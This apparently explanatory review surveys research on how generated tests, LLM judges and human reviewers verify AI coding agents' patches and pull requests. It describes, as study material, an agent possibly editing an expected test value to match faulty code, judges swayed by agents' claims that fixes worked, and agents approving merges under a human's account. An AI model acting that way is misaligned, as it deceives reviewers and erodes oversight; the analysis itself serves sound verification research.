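Tests and judges make different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) showed this on SWE-bench Verified. A 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each problem. A test writer of the same size explored the project and wrote tests, and a 14-billion-parameter judge read the attempts and estimated the probability that each was correct.

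| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Judge | 42.8% |
| Generated tests and the project's existing tests | 43.7% |
| Judge and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Judge, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| A perfect choice | 64.4% |

Tests alone and the judge alone both levelled off at around 43%, no matter how many more attempts the agent made. The tests often produced ties. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. For a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests were toxic, meaning that they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

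The combined method first keeps only the patches the judge rates highest. It then ranks these by the number of tests they pass, using the judge's probability to break ties. The initial filtering raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because it removed some wrong patches that toxic tests would have favoured.

Additional tests were also a better use of computing time than additional patches. Increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 21 raised the share of problems solved from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test writer five more times instead raised it to 49.3%.

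### A weak judge with the author's own tests

In all the experiments on test writers, either someone other than the program's author wrote the tests, or the author's tests helped choose among many programs. A program delivered with a passing suite is a different case, because the reviewer learns nothing new by running the author's tests again, though the reviewer's own tests can still fail.

CodeRM-8B's 100 test suites together accepted 16.5% of the incorrect programs written by Llama 3.1 8B and rejected 22.7% of the correct ones. If 60% of the programs were correct to begin with, about 88% of the accepted programs would be correct. Rerunning suites that every program already passes would leave the figure at 60%.

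The author's tests could still help a judge that reads them. Measuring this would take the same kind of trial as for human reviewers, with a weak judge in their place. *R2E-Gym* made a similar comparison, showing the judge either the patch alone or the patch with the full record of the agent's work, including its reasoning, its commands and their output. Adding the record raised the accuracy of the judge's verdicts from 68.0% to 71.8%, and the share of problems solved by its choices from 37.6% to 42.8%.

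So on average the author's material helped a judge less than half the author's size. But the record contains much more than tests, and the experiment doesn't isolate the tests' effect. Jain and colleagues also examined which passages received the most weight when the judge wrongly accepted a patch. In their example, these included the agent's statements that it had reproduced the problem, that the fix worked and that it had handled edge cases. An "all tests passed" message might mislead a judge in the same way, although a passage's weight doesn't prove that it caused the verdict.

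A judge would also have to recognise wrong expected results, which programmers often fail to do. *Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that one 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged up to 90% of official test cases. When models judged their own test cases, most of their mistakes were in accepting wrong ones. A fresh copy of the model that wrote `fee(12) == 10` might therefore approve it because of the same misreading. A different model might not share that misreading, but a weaker one may have misreadings of its own.

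Judging whether a test is informative is a separate task. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, without running any code, whether a new test would run successfully, increase coverage and catch more mutants. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69 out of 1. A reviewer could use such a model to find redundant tests in a long suite, but the test `fee(12) == 10` would do well on all three measures.

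A weak reviewer might get more from the author's tests by using only their inputs. A supplier could remove the expected results, have the reviewer work out the price for each age from the description, and then run the function. For age 12, the reviewer would write 0 and the function would return 10. The reviewer wouldn't see the author's wrong answer and wouldn't have to think of testing age 12. This works only if the author's suite includes the revealing input and the reviewer can calculate the right output. Even the best model trained with UTGen calculated the right output for only 59% of its tests on subtly faulty programs.

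## Tests in the review of pull requests

In most software projects, developers and agents submit changes for review as pull requests. A pull request includes a description of the change and shows the lines it would add and remove. Reviewers can comment, ask for revisions or approve the change, and a maintainer then decides whether to merge it.

Many projects also run automatic checks each time somebody adds to a pull request, a practice called continuous integration. The checks usually include the project's whole test suite plus any tests in the pull request, and the reviewer sees a green mark if everything passes. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) notes that every check should pass before a merge. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a project can enforce this and also require approval from someone other than the author.

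Suppose an agent rewrites the museum's ticket function with the faulty `age < 12` and adds tests for ages 5 and 30. The reviewer sees the new code and two new tests that pass. If the project already had the test `fee(12) == 0`, that test would fail, and the agent would have to correct the function or edit the test. The pull request would show such an edit as a deleted line with a 0 and an added line with a 10. A reviewer who reads the changes to the tests can therefore see that the expected fee was changed, which the finished test file would not show.

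### How often agents include tests

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,500 pull requests that five coding agents opened between January and July 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% to 52%.

Most of the increase came from OpenAI's Codex, which opened 69% of the pull requests in July. The share of its pull requests that included tests rose from 31% in May to 58% in July. For the other four agents together, the share rose only from about 33% to 38% over the same months.

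The table compares closed pull requests without tests (first figure) and with tests (second figure).

| Agent | Median lines changed | Median time to close | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 183 / 1,736 | 1.0 / 4.2 hours | 70.6% / 72.1% |
| Codex | 39 / 133 | about 2 minutes / under 1 minute | 86.2% / 85.2% |
| Copilot | 49 / 323 | 5.5 / 24.1 hours | 53.8% / 56.8% |
| Cursor | 139 / 852 | 0.6 / 7.0 hours | 75.6% / 71.6% |
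| Devin | 78 / 335 | 3.4 / 38.7 hours | 60.6% / 44.1% |

Pull requests with tests were much larger than those without, and they stayed open longer, except for Codex's. The longer times may be a sign of more human involvement, as Haque and colleagues interpret them, but large changes also take longer to review, and the figures include time spent waiting. Half of the Codex pull requests with tests closed within a minute, which isn't long enough to review 133 changed lines. The developer may have read the change before opening the pull request.

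Pull requests with and without tests were merged at similar rates, except for Devin's. However, the two groups contain different kinds of work. Depending on the agent, 1% to 13% of documentation changes touched a test file, compared with 30% to 58% of new features. Many of the pull requests without tests probably didn't need any. Haque and colleagues didn't assess how good the tests were.

### Agents and people in the same projects

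Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared agents with people, using 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. They counted 18,375 as agent-supported because they found traces of an agent, such as its name in the list of authors. The remaining 95,759 may include some where a developer used an agent without leaving a trace.

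Within a typical project, and for changes of the same size, agent-supported pull requests changed test code more often than other pull requests did (55.0% versus 45.8%). With all the projects pooled, the rates were nearly the same (60.1% and 59.4%) because agents did more of their work in projects that test less.

Agent-supported pull requests added new tests more often, with odds ratios of 1.50 to 1.58 depending on the type of change. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 40% chance to 50%. They modified existing tests less often, with odds ratios of 0.70 to 0.76, and also deleted them less often. Milanese and colleagues suggest that adding a test is easier to do in isolation, while changing an old one requires working out what it was for. If so, people may increasingly be the ones who keep old tests up to date.

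The new tests written by agents and people looked similar. Tests with assertions had an average of about 2.4 in both groups. About 6.4% of agents' tests had no checks, compared with 10.6% of people's, but the count left out checks in helper functions, where people put them more often.

The researchers measured coverage by building each project and running its tests before and after each change, which they managed to do for 95 projects. Among pull requests that changed both tests and production code (the code that users run), the test suite ran 51.3% of the new production lines in the agent-supported group and 48.1% in the other group. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a 3-point disadvantage for agents to a 9-point advantage. In both groups, the tests never ran about half of the new lines, which may be the more useful finding for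 a reviewer, because passing tests don't show whether those lines work.

In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised. This result is tentative because only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

An agent's tests may also repeat what the existing tests do. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) compared coverage with and without the agent's tests. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary, the agents' tests raised coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 22.5% of the Python ones. A test that doesn't raise coverage can still be valuable if it checks an input that the others miss, such as age 12.

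### Whether the tests check the change

A pull request can contain a test that has nothing to do with its main change. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure how well the two correspond. Their tool, also called VeeReview, uses the V-model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a level of testing. It looks for four pairs:

- a requirement and evidence that the change meets it
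- a change to the whole system's behaviour and a test of the whole system
- a change to how parts connect and a test of the connection
- a change to the code's logic and a unit test

A language model judges the first three pairs, and a fixed rule decides the last one. The rule counts a change as matched if the pull request contains a test or the project already has a test file with a related name. It doesn't check whether the test or test file runs the changed code.

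Dautovi and Wu applied the tool to 1,454 agent-authored pull requests, each paired with a human-authored one from the same project. Agents left changes without matching tests less often than people did on all four pairs, the opposite of what Dautovi and Wu had predicted. For unit tests, 42.3% of the agents' applicable changes had no match, compared with 48.4% of people's. After they adjusted for size and for whether the pull request linked to a reported issue, the remaining difference in matched changes could be due to chance.

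The larger differences on the other three pairs are hard to trust. Two people independently labelled 25 pull requests to check the tool. Dautovi and Wu had required at least 80% agreement on every pair, but after they and the raters settled the disagreements, the tool matched the final labels only 4% to 60% of the time. The model was also plainly wrong in 21 of the 77 cases it labelled as having no added test, because the pull request contained a test file.

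The two people barely agreed with each other either. Their kappa was 0.154, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the categories, but the result still suggests that a reviewer can't easily tell from a pull request alone whether somebody has tested the change properly.

### What reviewers say they need

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and ones written mainly by AI.

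| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justifies approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| I rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| I block approval if I can't resolve an uncertainty in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

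Reviewers said they looked at tests more when AI had written the change, but were less willing to approve it on the basis of those tests. These answers are consistent, since a test can help reviewers investigate a program without being enough to justify accepting it. Only 15.0% said they trust AI output if the tests pass. Still, nearly half said that missing or weak tests would make them stop and ask for more information, whoever had written the change.

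The question about approval didn't specify who wrote the tests. Many respondents may have assumed the AI wrote them along with the code, which would explain some of the drop from 41.0% to 23.8%. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-authored changes are harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

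Reviewers also wanted to know more about where an AI-authored change came from. About 36% chose a summary of which parts the AI had generated as one of the most useful things to receive, and 34% chose a statement that somebody could explain and maintain the change. For human-authored changes, the figures were 12% and 16%.

These answers are self-reports, and asking about human and AI authors side by side may have encouraged people to report a difference. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers saw code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect on which revisions the developers accepted.

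### Who approves the change

Review in real projects often appears to be lighter than the survey answers suggest. Based on counts in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 61% of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had reviews only from other agents and 10% only from people. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so people probably looked at a larger share than the records show.

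Review practice also seems to be getting stricter. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects with pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

Even a recorded approval doesn't establish that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company's rules required a passing test check and an approval from someone other than the author. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version of the code, excluding routine updates by a bot, met both conditions. But in 71 of them, the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's GitHub account. In at least 57 of the 71, an agent had also helped write the change.

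As the company intended, an agent reviewed each pull request, confirmed that the checks had passed and submitted the approval. Most of these approvals went through a script that approved a change only if every check on that exact version had passed. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Sometimes Manji made the decision and the agent passed it on, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which. Nobody can now establish whether a person reviewed the changes in the 71 merges.

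The green marks weren't always reliable either. On 1 October, when the company had switched off GitHub's enforcement during an emergency, a script recorded four merges as having passed. Three had failed the required test run, and the fourth had no run before it was merged. A new test that had passed in the automatic run also failed three of the five times an engineer ran it.

Manji asked the company's two engineers how they review. One leaves the line-by-line reading and the running of tests to agents and automatic checks, then verifies the agents' findings and decides. The other checks the tests that the agent wrote. Both said review had mattered most when they compared a change with something beyond the pull request. One gave the example of boundary values, the kind of check that would catch the fault in the museum case. They are only two people, and Manji is their manager, but their answers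 describe work that GitHub's records don't show.

### What a merge says about the tests

Maintainers seem to respond to test results. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds that an agent's pull request would be merged. The effect of the agent's own tests is less clear. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that security-related pull requests by AI had roughly half the odds of being merged when they included test code (an odds ratio of 0.51), and suggests that the tests may be noisy or unconvincing.

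But the same pattern could arise if tests had no effect. Suppose agents open 100 hard pull requests and 100 easy ones, and add tests to 70 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones. Maintainers ignore the tests and merge 60% of the hard ones and 85% of the easy ones. They would then merge 66% of the pull requests with tests and 78% of those without, an odds ratio of about 0.53. The security study adjusted for some other factors, but it can't rule out differences in difficulty that it didn't measure.

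The bias can also make tests look more useful than they are, because careful projects may both insist on tests and attract better changes. Projects do differ in how readily they merge agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of agents' fixes for slow code, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

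*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 68.4% of agents' pull requests reviewed only by people and 45.2% of those reviewed only by automated reviewers. The gap may exist because human reviewers improved the changes, or because they spent their time on the ones they already expected to merge.

Even without these biases, merge rates would measure acceptance rather than correctness, because a wrong program that a maintainer merges counts as a success in all these figures. Researchers could instead count how often projects later undo a merge, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that projects also undo merges for reasons other than errors, such as a redesign.

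### Saving effort or replacing inspection

Running the tests automatically can save a reviewer work by catching a broken change before anyone reads it. New tests also give the reviewer concrete examples to check. In a controlled experiment with a few programmers, participants reported a lower workload when they approved or rejected such examples. The reviewer can then spend more time on questions that tests can't settle, such as whether a museum meant its age limit to include twelve-year-olds.

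However, tests also give the reviewer more to read. When an agent-supported pull request in Milanese's study changed both tests and production code, about half of the changed lines were tests. If reviewers read those lines as carefully as the rest, the tests may take more time than they save. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That figure covers AI-generated code with or without tests.

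Reviewers can skip the extra reading and rely on the green mark that shows the tests passed, but then the test run replaces inspection. Bashi AI's approval script shows how easily a company can build this into its process. Mistakes that get through may also last, because tests that expect the faulty behavior rarely fail until somebody corrects the code.

The field data can't show which of these effects is larger. In Milanese's study, projects merged agent-supported pull requests after a median of 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the others. Reviewers might have been quicker because the tests helped them, because they skipped reading the code, or because agents got simpler tasks. None of these studies measured how long people spent reading or how many wrong changes they approved because the tests passed.

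A project could find out how tests affect review by having its agent include new tests in a randomly chosen half of its pull requests. It would record how long reviewers spent on each pull request, then have somebody thoroughly check a random sample of the merged changes for faults. Bug reports wouldn't be enough, because many faults go unreported. For example, parents who pay 10 for a twelve-year-old may never learn that admission should have been free.
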